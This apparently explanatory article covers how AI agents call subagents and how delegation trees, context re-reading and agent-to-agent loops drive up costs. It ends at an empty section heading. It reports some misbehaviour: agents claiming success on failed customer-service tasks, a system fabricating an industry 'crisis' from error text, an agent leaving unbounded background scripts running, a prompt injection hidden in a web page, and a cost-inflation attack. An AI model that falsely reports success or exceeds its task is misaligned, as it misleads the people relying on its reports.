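# Cascades, loops and runaway costs when AI agents call other agents

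## How AI agents call other agents

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and lets it use tools to search the web, run code, edit files or send messages. One of those tools may start a second agent to do part of the job, and that agent may be able to start others. Developers build systems this way so that parts of a large task can run at the same time, but a fault in one agent can then spread to many. Agents may repeat work until the bill is very large, overload a service they all depend on, or treat a false statement as true and build on it. A cascade is a failure that spreads because each affected part causes others to fail. Engineers who run programs across many networked computers have dealt with cascades for decades. Language models add further difficulties, mostly because they exchange ordinary prose and because providers charge for the text a model reads and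 writes.

Only a minority of users run several agents at once, though the practice is growing. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, whose active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users had three or more Codex agents running at once at some point each week. In the week before June 11, 2026, 63.9% of users on personal plans and 67.4% on business plans never ran two at the same time. Among OpenAI's own staff, who have no usage limits, 28.6% ran five or more at once. The heaviest internal users ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). These figures count separate conversations that one person runs side by side, so they do not show how often agents start other agents.

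### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the surrounding program turns it into an agent. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model's output may include a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it does, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the prompt to the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a final message with no tool call.

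Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a request to fix failing software tests. Claude runs the tests and sees three failures. It then reads the two relevant files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports that all three pass. A developer can cap the number of passes through this loop or the money spent. Without a cap, the loop continues until the model produces a final answer, which can take a long time if the request is as open as "improve this codebase".

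Models read and write text in units called tokens, each often part of a word, and providers charge for both the input tokens a model reads and the output tokens it writes. The program sends the accumulated history at every step, so the input keeps growing. If a prompt starts at *p* tokens and each step adds *a* more, the model reads *kp* + *ak*(*k* − 1)/2 tokens in total over *k* calls. With a starting prompt of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 more per step, the model reads 95,000 tokens over ten calls and 5.45 million over a hundred, about 57 times as many.

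Two techniques limit this growth. Providers can store the computation for the part of a prompt that repeats exactly, and Bolin notes that the work of running the model then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. When a conversation approaches the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, the program can also replace the older history with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

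### A delegated call, step by step

A company might ask a lead agent for a report on the heat pump market. The lead agent calls four research agents to cover demand, competitors, prices and regulation. Each research agent may call helpers to collect material and a checker to test its findings. The lead agent is called an orchestrator because it divides the task, gives the parts to other agents and combines their results. The agents it calls are subagents.

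To the lead agent's model, calling the price researcher is one more tool call. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the calling model writes a task message that summarises the job, and the program starts a subagent with a new context window. The subagent does not see the caller's conversation or the files the caller has read, as Anthropic explains, although it does receive its own standing instructions and usually the project's. It then runs a loop of its own, which might involve dozens of searches. When it has finished, only its final report goes back into the caller's context. (Claude Code also offers a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation.)

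This keeps the lead agent's prompt short, but information can be lost in both the task message and the report. If the company wants industrial heat pumps left out and the lead agent omits this from the task message, the price researcher has no other source for that instruction. The researcher may also take a price from an undated blog post and report only the price, so the lead agent receives no sign that the figure may be unreliable.

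A task message with too little detail can also raise the cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that agents used 29.7% more tokens on coding tasks when they received a plain prose description of the problem instead of a full specification. The number of steps to a successful result rose by 16.4%. The tests covered task descriptions for a single agent, not messages that one agent writes for another, but a subagent that has to work out what its caller meant is in much the same position.

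Callers can start several subagents at once. For example, Codex can assign one agent to each of six aspects of a code review, wait for all the results and return a single response, so the user has to wait for the slowest agent. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, using subagents costs more than a comparable single-agent run because each subagent does its own model and tool work.

Some systems instead use a handoff, where one agent passes control of the task to another and does not wait for an answer. In customer service, a triage agent might hand a conversation to a refund agent, which then replies to the customer directly. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this with "agents as tools", the arrangement in the heat-pump example, where the lead agent stays in charge of the final reply. A lead agent can check a report for mistakes before using it, but a triage agent that has handed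 over the conversation can no longer check the refund agent's replies.

### Call graphs

A call graph uses points joined by arrows to show which agent called which. Four shapes describe most systems.

| Shape | How the arrows run | In the heat-pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent passes its output to the next | researcher → writer → checker |
| Tree | An orchestrator starts subagents, which may start their own | lead agent → four researchers → helpers and checkers |
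| Peers | Agents message one another with no central controller | price researcher ⇄ competitor researcher |
| Cycle | The arrows lead back to an earlier agent | researcher → checker → researcher |

Depth and fan-out describe the size of a tree. Depth is the number of calls between the first agent and a given subagent, so the researchers are at depth 1 and their helpers at depth 2. Fan-out is the number of subagents that one agent starts, which is four for the lead agent. Increasing either can multiply the number of calls.

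Papers classify these shapes in slightly different ways. *ST-EVO* (2026) separates a "star", which has one central agent and a single ring of workers, from a tree, which has several levels, and treats the general graph as the form that includes all the others. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls a system hierarchical if agents at each level can start agents at the next. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) calls a system "hybrid" if it has an orchestrator but lets some workers talk to one another. Microsoft's Agent Framework gives developers ready-made patterns for agents that work in sequence, in parallel, by handoff, in a group chat or under a manager.

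Cycles are often useful. A checker that finds an error should be able to send the draft back, and the researcher should be able to resubmit it. But a cycle's structure doesn't determine when it ends. Peers that reply to each other also form a cycle, as do two agents that can each hand a customer to the other. A tree can also gain a cycle while it is running. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a subagent can message the agent that launched it, and the program then resumes that agent.

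In some systems a developer fixes the sequence of agents in advance, while in others the model chooses which agents to call during the run. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes a range of systems, and at the far end agents write the prompts for their own subagents. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 multi-agent systems repeatedly and found that which agents interacted stayed fairly stable, but the order of the calls changed from run to run. A call graph from one run is therefore a reasonable guide to a system's structure but a poor guide to the exact order of calls in the next run. They also found that the design of the system affected resource use more than the choice of model did.

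### What travels along a call

Three things pass between a caller and a subagent, and they cause different kinds of trouble.

Each task message a caller sends to a subagent leads to model calls, searches and other tool use, which put load on services and cost money. In Claude Code, a subagent's requests count towards the same usage limits as the main conversation, so the heat-pump researchers share one allowance even though they cannot see each other's work.

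Failure signals, such as error messages, timeouts and notices that a service is refusing requests, travel back to the caller. They show that something went wrong, but not necessarily what. A signal can arrive with usable text. For example, if an overloaded server cuts off a subagent in Anthropic's Claude Code partway through its report, the program may return the partial report with a note that the subagent did not finish. If the calling model ignores the note, it will treat the partial report as complete.

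The calling agent sends instructions in the task message, and the subagent returns claims in its report. A report can also include instructions by accident. For example, the price researcher may read a web page with a hidden line telling AI agents to recommend a particular brand, and copy that line into its findings. Claude Code scans subagent reports for some text patterns of this kind and labels each report as the subagent's words, which do not carry the user's authority. According to Anthropic, the scan does not judge whether the text is malicious.

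A caller that responds to a timeout by resending the request turns a failure signal into more work, possibly for a service that was already struggling. A model can also treat an error message as content. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes an incident in a personal-assistant system that Wu designed and operates. A logging bug saved a web server's error page in a store of material for later analysis. The next model read the error text and wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models. There was no such crisis, but the system sent the analysis to its user as a routine digest, and every automated test continued to pass. Four of the 22 incidents that Wu documented over eight weeks involved this kind of fabrication. This is one operator's account of one system, so it shows that such fabrication can happen, but not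 how common it is elsewhere.

### How an agent call differs from an ordinary software call

Programs have long called other programs. A shop's website, for example, queries a stock service for the number of heat pumps in the warehouse and usually gets an answer in a fraction of a second, at a negligible and fairly predictable cost. Calls to agents differ in several ways that matter when something goes wrong.

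Agents are slow and can work for minutes or hours. By default, Codex's tool for large batches of subagents times out each worker after 1,800 seconds, or half an hour. People seem willing to wait. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 66% of practitioners accepted response times of more than a minute. But a long wait makes it hard for a caller to tell a slow subagent from a stuck one.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 500 programming problems, four times each. The agents used over a thousand times as many tokens as an ordinary chat about code, mostly because they kept rereading their accumulated context. On the same problem, the most expensive of a model's four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as much. Accuracy tended to peak at intermediate cost, and in the expensive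 runs the agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. The user pays for the tokens whether or not the task succeeds. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study, so the amounts will have changed, but context still accumulates because agents work in a loop.

Perhaps the most awkward difference is that an agent can return a fluent wrong answer with no failure signal. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs of a customer-service test that compares what an agent did with the actual state of a database. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 36% of those they claimed success, for example by confirming a refund that did not exist. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail tasks, but only 3% for telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. That check is a plausible explanation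 for the lower share, but one domain is not enough to prove it.

Ordinary software can fail this way too. A data service can return the wrong number in a correctly formatted reply with a status code for success, and *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) includes measurements of such faults in 15 real services. Agents differ in degree, partly because their errors are harder for a caller to catch. If the stock service counts the heat pumps that are in the warehouse and those that are not, the two numbers must add up to the total, and a few lines of code can test that. Code can test very little of a researcher's paragraph on the outlook for heat-pump prices in this way. The lead agent can read the paragraph and judge whether it sounds right, or pay for another agent to check it.

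## How delegation multiplies calls and cost

A system of agents can run up a large bill even if every agent does its job correctly, because the agents may delegate too often or work too long on a task that isn't worth it. Microsoft calculates the cost of a run by multiplying the tokens in each model call by their price and adding up all the calls. Delegation increases the number of calls, and agents that run for a long time use more tokens in each one.

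### Counting the agents in a tree

In the heat-pump example, the lead agent starts four researchers. Suppose each researcher starts four helpers, and each helper starts four more agents to check individual sources. That makes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 agents. In general, a tree with fan-out *b* and depth *d* contains

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ = (*b*ᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(*b* − 1)

agents, for any *b* above 1. The total grows quickly with both numbers:

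| Fan-out | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| 4 | 5 | 21 | 85 | 341 |
| 8 | 9 | 73 | 585 | 4,681 |

In this example, 64 of the 85 agents are at the bottom of the tree, so one extra level of delegation roughly multiplies the total by the fan-out. Each agent also makes many model calls. At 20 calls each, 85 agents make 1,700 calls. Retries after failed calls would add to that.

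The running time gives little warning. If subagents run in parallel and each agent's own work takes ten minutes, the whole tree finishes in about 40 minutes, although the agents have done more than 14 hours of work in total. No single agent's behaviour looks odd either. Each has started four subagents, which may be a sensible number for its part of the job, and its prompt contains nothing about the size of the whole tree.

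### When the number of subagents varies

In practice, some agents start several subagents and many start none. Let *m* be the average number that each agent starts. The first agent then starts *m* subagents on average, those start *m*² between them, and so on, so the expected total is 1 + *m* + *m*² + … If *m* is below 1, each level is smaller on average than the last and the sum is 1/(1 − *m*). That is 2 agents at *m* = 0.5, 10 at *m* = 0.9 and 100 at *m* = 0.99. If *m* is 1 or more, the levels don't shrink and the expected total has no limit. Mathematicians call this a branching process.

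Because of this threshold, a small change in a prompt or a model can greatly change the bill. Suppose an agent delegates 30% of the time and starts three subagents each time. Then *m* is 0.9 and an average run involves 10 agents. If a new prompt raises the delegation rate to 33%, *m* becomes 0.99 and the average run involves 100. At 34%, *m* is just over 1, and about one run in fifty would keep growing until something outside it, such as a spending limit, stopped it.

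The average is also far from what a typical run looks like. At 33%, two-thirds of runs still involve only one agent, and a small number of very large runs raise the average to 100. A developer who tries the new prompt on ten tasks may well see no difference.

This calculation assumes that an agent is equally likely to delegate however small its task is. In practice, a subagent with a narrow task probably delegates less often than the lead agent, which would keep most trees small. Some programs also cap the depth of the tree or the number of agents. The threshold shows how sensitive the total can be, but it doesn't predict the size of any particular system.

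Developers can adjust the delegation rate through prompts. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* recommends that users who want parallel subagents ask for them explicitly. Its sample wording tells the model not to start a subagent for work it can finish in a single response, and to start several when it has many files to read. The rate also varies by model. Anthropic's guidance for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, warned that it had a strong tendency to start subagents, so switching models could change *m* even if the prompt stayed the same. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that early versions of its own research system started 50 subagents for simple queries.

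### Re-reading the conversation

Costs also grow inside each agent, because the model reprocesses the accumulated history on every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes a total of 2.55 million input tokens over 50 turns and about 250 million over 500, which is 98 times as many tokens for ten times as many turns.

This is quadratic growth, but the number of calls matters as well as the number of tokens, because re-reading costs depend on one multiplied by the other. *expensively quadratic*, an analysis by exe.dev, which makes the coding agent Shelley, found that conversations reached the same length with very different numbers of model calls. exe.dev therefore considers it a mistake for a tool to refuse to return a large file in one piece. The agent will read the whole file anyway, and if that takes five calls, the program sends the rest of the conversation five times.

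A program can avoid the quadratic growth by holding the context to a fixed size, though it is hard to decide what to leave out. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compares a fixed context of 4,000 tokens with sending the full history, for a conversation that adds 500 tokens per turn. Sending the full history takes about 6 times as many input tokens over 100 turns, and about 13 times as many over 200.

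### What caching, summaries and subagents change

Storing the computation for repeated text, known as prompt caching, also lowers the price of that text. At the prices that exe.dev used for Claude Opus 4.5, a million input tokens cost $5. Storing text in the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs a tenth. Applying those prices to an agent that adds 2,000 tokens per turn gives the following input costs, before any charge for output:

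| Arrangement | Tokens read | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 50 turns | 2.55 million | $12.75 | $1.85 |
| One agent, 500 turns | 250.5 million | $1,252.50 | $131 |
| Ten agents, 50 turns each | 25.5 million | $127.50 | $18.50 |

Caching cuts the input cost by 85% to 90% in these examples, but ten times as many turns still cost about 71 times as much.

Savings of this size occur in practice. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, recorded one developer's use of Claude Code over 28 days. The cache supplied 99.3% of the input, which cut the bill by 88.6%. Even so, re-reading can still be the largest expense. In a $12.93 coding conversation that exe.dev analysed, cache reads made up half the cost by the time the context reached 27,500 tokens, and 87% by the end. *Harness or Model?* (2026) found that cache reads made up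 58% to 65% of the cost of coding runs with Claude Opus 4.8. *Watch out for cache read costs* puts the cost of cache reads at $16.31 for a single 100-turn run with the more recent Claude Opus 5.

Caches also expire. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* gives their lifetime as one hour for subscribers and five minutes by default for developers who pay by the token. A lead agent's cache may therefore expire while it waits ten minutes for its subagents. If its context holds 200,000 tokens, the next call then costs $1.25 instead of $0.10 at the prices above. Changing the model partway through a conversation has the same effect, because each model has its own cache.

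Summarising the history, which developers call compaction, makes every later call smaller. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) reports that a web-browsing agent's context passed 43,000 tokens after 15 actions when the program kept the full history, but levelled off at around 12,600 when it kept only summaries. However, the model has to read the whole conversation once more to write the summary, so Anthropic warns that compacting a large context is itself a large request.

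Summaries can also leave out something the agent needs later. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested data-analysis agents and found that, in runs where the full history exceeded 60,000 tokens per call, compaction halved the tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Some agents went into long repetitive runs, largely because they had to fetch information that the summary had dropped.

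Delegation can lower the bill when each subagent has its own context. In the last row of the table, ten agents that each start with a fresh context share the same 500 turns as in the row above, and the input cost falls from $131 to $18.50. Having each agent first read 20,000 tokens of shared files would add only about $6. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a system that also limits the orchestrator's context. Each subagent receives a short task description and replies once, and the orchestrator keeps a fixed-length record of each step instead of the full exchange.

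The saving depends on dividing the work into parts that need little from one another. If each of the ten agents had to read everything the others had found, most of the saving would disappear. According to Anthropic, subagents are worth using for jobs that produce a lot of output the main conversation does not need, such as searching a long log file. For a small job, a subagent is "just overhead", since it may have to re-read files the main agent has already read.

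### Measured costs

Systems with several agents usually cost more than a single agent because developers use them to do more work, not just to divide up the same work. The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which reported that its research system used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* also cites this figure. Only part of the difference comes from having several agents, because a single agent also uses many more tokens than a chat does.

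Anthropic also gives a more direct comparison for Claude Code's "agent teams", in which several copies of the agent work side by side and message one another. It says these teams use about 7 times as many tokens as a standard session when the members draw up plans before acting, and that token use is roughly proportional to team size.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system, using the same model and instructions. Tokens per agent fell until teams reached around eight agents, then rose. The paper describes eight as an efficient size, but total token use kept rising with team size, so eight-agent teams still cost more than smaller ones. Someone paying for the whole team benefits from the larger size only if it also produces better software or finishes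 sooner.

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that, in a competition on industrial maintenance tasks, single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens on average as multi-agent runs. However, the two groups had different tasks, and the single-agent group included the kind of task that used the most tokens. Averages across different tasks can mislead, so this result is weak evidence of which design is cheaper for a given job.

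Bills for larger projects reach hundreds of dollars. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes a team of agents that plans and runs research experiments. A typical campaign of 50 experiments cost $3 to $4 per experiment in model use, not counting the computers that ran the experiments. Token and call counts are only a rough guide to the bill, partly because token prices differ between models. On one set of tasks, the Claude Sonnet 4.6 campaign used 195 million tokens and cost about $120, while the Claude Opus 4.6 campaign used 117 million more expensive tokens and cost about $200.

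*kv agent* reports that running Claude Code on 30 software bugs cost an average of $0.74 per bug, but one bug cost more than $3.20.

Costs vary between repeated runs of the same task as well as between tasks. Bai and colleagues found that a coding agent's most expensive run on a problem typically cost twice as much as its cheapest. Most of the eight models they tested also used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The increase was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. They suggest one likely explanation is that models can't reliably recognise an unsolvable task and stop. If so, when a lead agent delegates an impossible task, the failure may cost more than a success would have.

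AlphaLab's five repeat runs varied less, using 74 to 97 million input tokens each. They shared the same early stages, which removes some of the variation. A long campaign also has many steps, so unusually high and low token use may partly cancel out across them. This would not help if a fault affected every step or the tree of calls kept growing.

Expensive tasks are hard to identify in advance. Bai and colleagues compared token use with expert estimates of how long each problem would take a person. About 7% of the problems that experts rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. They also asked the agents to estimate their token use beforehand. Every model's estimates were too low, and the correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. For two of the older models, producing the estimate cost more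 than twice as much as the task itself.

*TokenCast* (2026) instead updates its forecast as the agent works, without making extra model calls. This can give an early warning during a run, but it doesn't remove the problem for an orchestrator, which has to decide whether to start a subagent before there is any work to measure.

Cost measurements can be wrong. *Harness or Model?* corrects its own accounts, which had counted some cached tokens twice and overstated the cost of certain runs by up to 7.7 times. Anthropic fixed a similar fault in Claude Code's usage report. After a single call to an outside tool server, the program had attributed every later request to that server. A developer who relied on either set of figures could have tried to cut the wrong cost.

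All of these costs arose in ordinary use, but someone can also inflate them deliberately. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed that chains of tool calls could be made to raise the cost of a query by up to 658 times while the agent still completed its task.

### When the extra cost is worth paying

Some tasks benefit greatly from several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compared single agents with four multi-agent designs on six sets of tasks, allowing each design a similar number of steps. On financial analysis, a lead agent with subagents raised the average score by 80.8%, from 0.349 to 0.631. The subagents could look into regulatory filings, news and other material at the same time, while a single agent went through them one by one and covered less material.

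Every multi-agent design did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task set in Minecraft. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the item. The multi-agent system assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting job was necessary. The other two agents used up steps on messages about information that was already available. On other tasks, the best multi-agent design did 9.2% better than a single agent at web research, but all four designs did slightly worse at software bugs.

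| Task | Change in score from using several agents |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | −11% to +6% |
| Software bugs | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

The designs also differed in overhead, measured in turns and messages rather than tokens. Overhead was 58% for agents that worked without communicating, 285% for a lead agent with subagents, and 515% for a lead agent whose workers also messaged each other directly. If the 285% average held for the financial tasks, nearly four times as much activity produced 1.8 times the score. That could be worthwhile for an investment decision, but probably not for a routine summary.

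A strong single agent leaves less room for improvement. In these tests, adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent scored above about 45%. The models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later models are considerably stronger, so a single agent may now be enough for some tasks that once benefited from a team. But better models can also attempt harder tasks, where a team may again be useful.

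Similarly, Anthropic recommends Claude Code's agent teams for work that members can do independently, and a single session or ordinary subagents for sequential steps, edits to the same file or work with many dependencies. By that test, the four heat-pump researchers are a reasonable use of delegation, since demand, competitors, prices and regulation can mostly be studied separately. Having four agents write the final report together would be much harder to justify.

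## How agents keep each other running in loops

The trees in the previous section become expensive because agents keep starting new agents. Two agents can also run up a bill without starting any others, if each one's output gives the other a reason to continue. This can happen even if neither malfunctions, because an agent decides what to do from its instructions and the messages it can see, and these may not specify when the exchange should end.

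In most recorded loops, agents pass a request back and forth, a worker and a checker never agree that the work is finished, agents keep replying to each other, or an agent keeps checking on something it is waiting for.

### Passing a request back and forth

tianpan.co's *The Closed-Loop Escalation Bug*, a post on an engineering blog, gives the example of a support agent and a billing agent in customer service. The support agent's instructions tell it to hand billing questions to the billing agent. The billing agent's instructions tell it to hand service questions to support. A customer then complains about a charge for support that never arrived, and asks for access to the service again.

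1. The support agent reads about the charge and hands the conversation to billing.
2. The billing agent reads the request for access and hands the conversation back.
3. The support agent finds that the conversation still mentions a charge, and hands it to billing again.

In this example, the agents pass the conversation between them forty times before a limit stops it. A widely repeated story about a $47,000 bill describes the same pattern.

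Neither team is likely to notice, because the support and billing dashboards each count a transfer to the other team as a success. Testing the two agents separately doesn't reveal the problem either, because each agent answers questions in its own area correctly. A useful test would send requests that belong to both areas and check that each conversation ends within a few handoffs.

tianpan.co recommends a shared log of handoffs, which the supervising program reads before every transfer. An agent that has just passed on a conversation could then get it back only for a stated reason. The post also recommends letting an agent refuse a transfer and explain why. Otherwise the billing agent can deal with a conversation it considers misplaced only by handing it on.

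### A worker and a checker that never agree

In the heat-pump example, the price researcher sends a draft to a checker instructed to find faults. The checker objects to an undated source. The researcher replaces it with a dated one that gives prices in another currency, and the checker objects to the currency. Both agents are doing their jobs, but a thorough checker can find something to criticise in almost any draft. The exchange can continue indefinitely if the checker's instructions don't define what is good enough, or if it demands something that doesn't exist, such as a publication date for an undated page.

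Codex has a goal feature that keeps an agent working until it has met an objective. In August 2026 OpenAI listed several faults that had wasted users' allowances, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *OpenAI要给Codex、ChatGPT Work付费用户集体回血了* (2026). Some Codex agents carried on after they had met their goal, and others kept retrying a broken tool. In some cases this used 15% to 70% of a user's weekly allowance.

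Another fault affected the background agents that maintain Codex's memory. Some inherited a "stop hook", a check that an agent must pass before it can finish, but had no way to pass it. In one case the program could run the check up to 15,000 times. The fault affected fewer than 1% of users, and OpenAI has fixed it.

An agent can also loop if it loses the record of what it has done. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop* (2026), describes asking for a fairly small change to a project. Codex announced what it would change, compacted its context, then announced much the same changes again. This continued for nine hours and used up the user's weekly allowance. The post is one user's account and does not establish the cause, but the summaries may have left out the fact that Codex had already done the work. Another possible cause is a fault on OpenAI's August list,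 in which compaction left old images in the context, which could therefore stay large enough to trigger another compaction straight away.

### Agents that keep replying

The program that runs an agent normally calls the model whenever a message arrives, and the model writes a response. If the program sends that response to a second agent that works the same way, even a goodbye gets a reply.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which two agents kept each other talking. An agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices, and the company added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's chief executive. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius had to report to it in a chat channel. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two had been talking all night and had moved from business to "eternal transcendence". In the published extract, Cash announces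 an "ultimate final achievement", and Claudius replies with its own "ultimate final response and conclusion". Both messages give the achievement's duration as 12 hours and 47 minutes.

Anthropic does not report how many messages the agents exchanged or what they cost. It notes that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses, which may help explain why neither changed the subject. More forceful prompting eventually stopped the overnight conversations.

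A deliberate test produced a much longer exchange. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers tried to break a group of agents over two weeks. The agents ran continuously on their own virtual machines, with email, file storage and accounts on the chat service Discord. One researcher tried four times to draw two of them, Ash and Flux, into a loop.

| Request | Result |
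|---|---|
| Ash should look for recently changed files until nothing changes | Ash checked at increasing intervals and stopped after about three minutes |
| Ash should write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that file | Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and announced that setup was complete |
| Ash should compare notes with Flux | Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but ended the exchange after about six minutes |
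| Each agent should answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question | The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens |

The nine-day exchange shows that agents told to continue forever may do so for days without asking when to stop. It doesn't show that agents fall into such loops unprompted, because these agents had effectively been given that instruction. These agents also took on new work. Ash and Flux designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

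The background scripts may be the more practical concern because the original request was ordinary. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to shut down. But it left the existing scripts running and offered to build a more scalable version.

The idea for the test came from a false alarm. Two agents appeared to be stuck in a loop, and their owner panicked and shut one down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages.

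An agent needs a way to stay silent as well as an instruction to stop. In another of the tests, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered whenever someone new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could not mute incoming messages. OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, partly solved this for routine check-ins by letting an agent with nothing to report return a fixed code, which the program discarded instead of sending. The same method would let an agent end a conversation with another agent.

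### Checking again and again while waiting

An agent that needs the result of a test, or of another agent's work, can end its turn and let the program wake it when the result is ready. Waiting this way uses no tokens. The agent can instead poll, which means checking repeatedly whether the result has arrived. Every check makes the model process the whole conversation again, even if nothing has changed.

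In September 2026 the software company Relux Works traced a polling loop in its own use of Codex. The company's *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* describes an orchestrator that was waiting for its subagents while the goal feature was on.

1. The model checked on the subagents, found them still running and ended its turn.
2. The goal was still unmet, so Codex restarted the model 0.03 seconds later.
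3. The model checked again, because the goal feature accepted waiting only if the model had polled a running process.

Codex had a tool that let a model pause, but supplied it only to GPT-6 Astra, and this orchestrator used a different model. Codex restarted the model 173 times in 48 minutes, and each time the model reread between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens. The loop ended when the model's provider refused further requests.

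Relux Works then examined 3,808 of its sessions from July to September. The 52 sessions that used the goal feature accounted for half of the 59.2 billion input tokens, or about 570 million per session, compared with about 8 million for the others. Waiting did not cause all of the difference, since people use the goal feature for long tasks that would need more tokens anyway. Token use during the waiting itself is a better measure. An hour of waiting used 83 to 188 million tokens, though the company estimates that half a million could have been enough.

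Caching made these tokens cheaper, as 97.8% of the input in the logs came from the cache. An hour of waiting would still cost roughly $50 to $120 at the Claude Opus 4.5 prices in the previous section. The effect on a subscription is harder to calculate because OpenAI doesn't publish the formula for converting tokens into a share of the weekly limit. Relux Works first suggested that cached tokens counted in full, then withdrew the claim after readers challenged it. Outsiders can't check the totals because Relux Works hasn't published its logs, but its explanation of the mechanism links to Codex's public source code.

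The company proposed giving every model the pause tool, having agents wait for all their subagents with a single call, and putting a budget on every goal, but it had not yet tested these remedies at scale. Where polling is unavoidable, lengthening the gap between checks greatly reduces the number of checks. If the gap starts at one minute and doubles each time, an agent makes five checks in an hour, compared with more than 200 if it checks every 17 seconds.

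### Loop gain

Some loops run at a steady rate, while others grow with every round. Loop gain is the factor by which each round multiplies a quantity, such as a price or the number of messages. The quantity grows if the gain is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

Two pricing programs on Amazon got caught in a loop in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen's lab wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but two sellers were offering new ones for more than $1.7 million each. Eisen worked out the cause by following the prices from day to day (*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011).

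Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. This made profnath's copy slightly cheaper. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Eisen suspected that bordeebook did not have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone placed an order, so it needed a margin. Either rule makes sense by itself. Together they gave a loop gain of

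0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

so both prices rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. Eight such rounds took the higher price from $3,536,675.57 to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's fell to $134.97.

Cutting the price did not change the loop gain. If both sellers had kept their old rules, the higher of the two prices would have passed $1 million again in about 38 days. The growth would have stopped only if bordeebook had cut its markup from 27% to less than 0.2%, or if one of the sellers had set a maximum price.

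Two agents that always send one reply to each message have a loop gain of 1, so they carry on at a steady rate until something stops them. If each agent has a 5% chance of not replying, the exchange lasts 20 messages on average. If three agents share a group chat and each one answers every message from the other two, every message produces two more, and the tenth round of replies contains 1,024 messages.

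Whether a worker and a checker keep looping depends on how many faults remain in the draft after each round. If the worker adds one new fault for every two it corrects, eight faults become four, then two, then one. If it adds as many as it corrects, the number doesn't fall, and the checker always finds something to object to.

A steady exchange still becomes more expensive as the agents' contexts grow, but even a long loop can be cheap. Ash and Flux used about 60,000 tokens in nine days, which would cost around 30 cents at $5 per million tokens. The polling orchestrator used more tokens than that in a single check.

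### How common loops are

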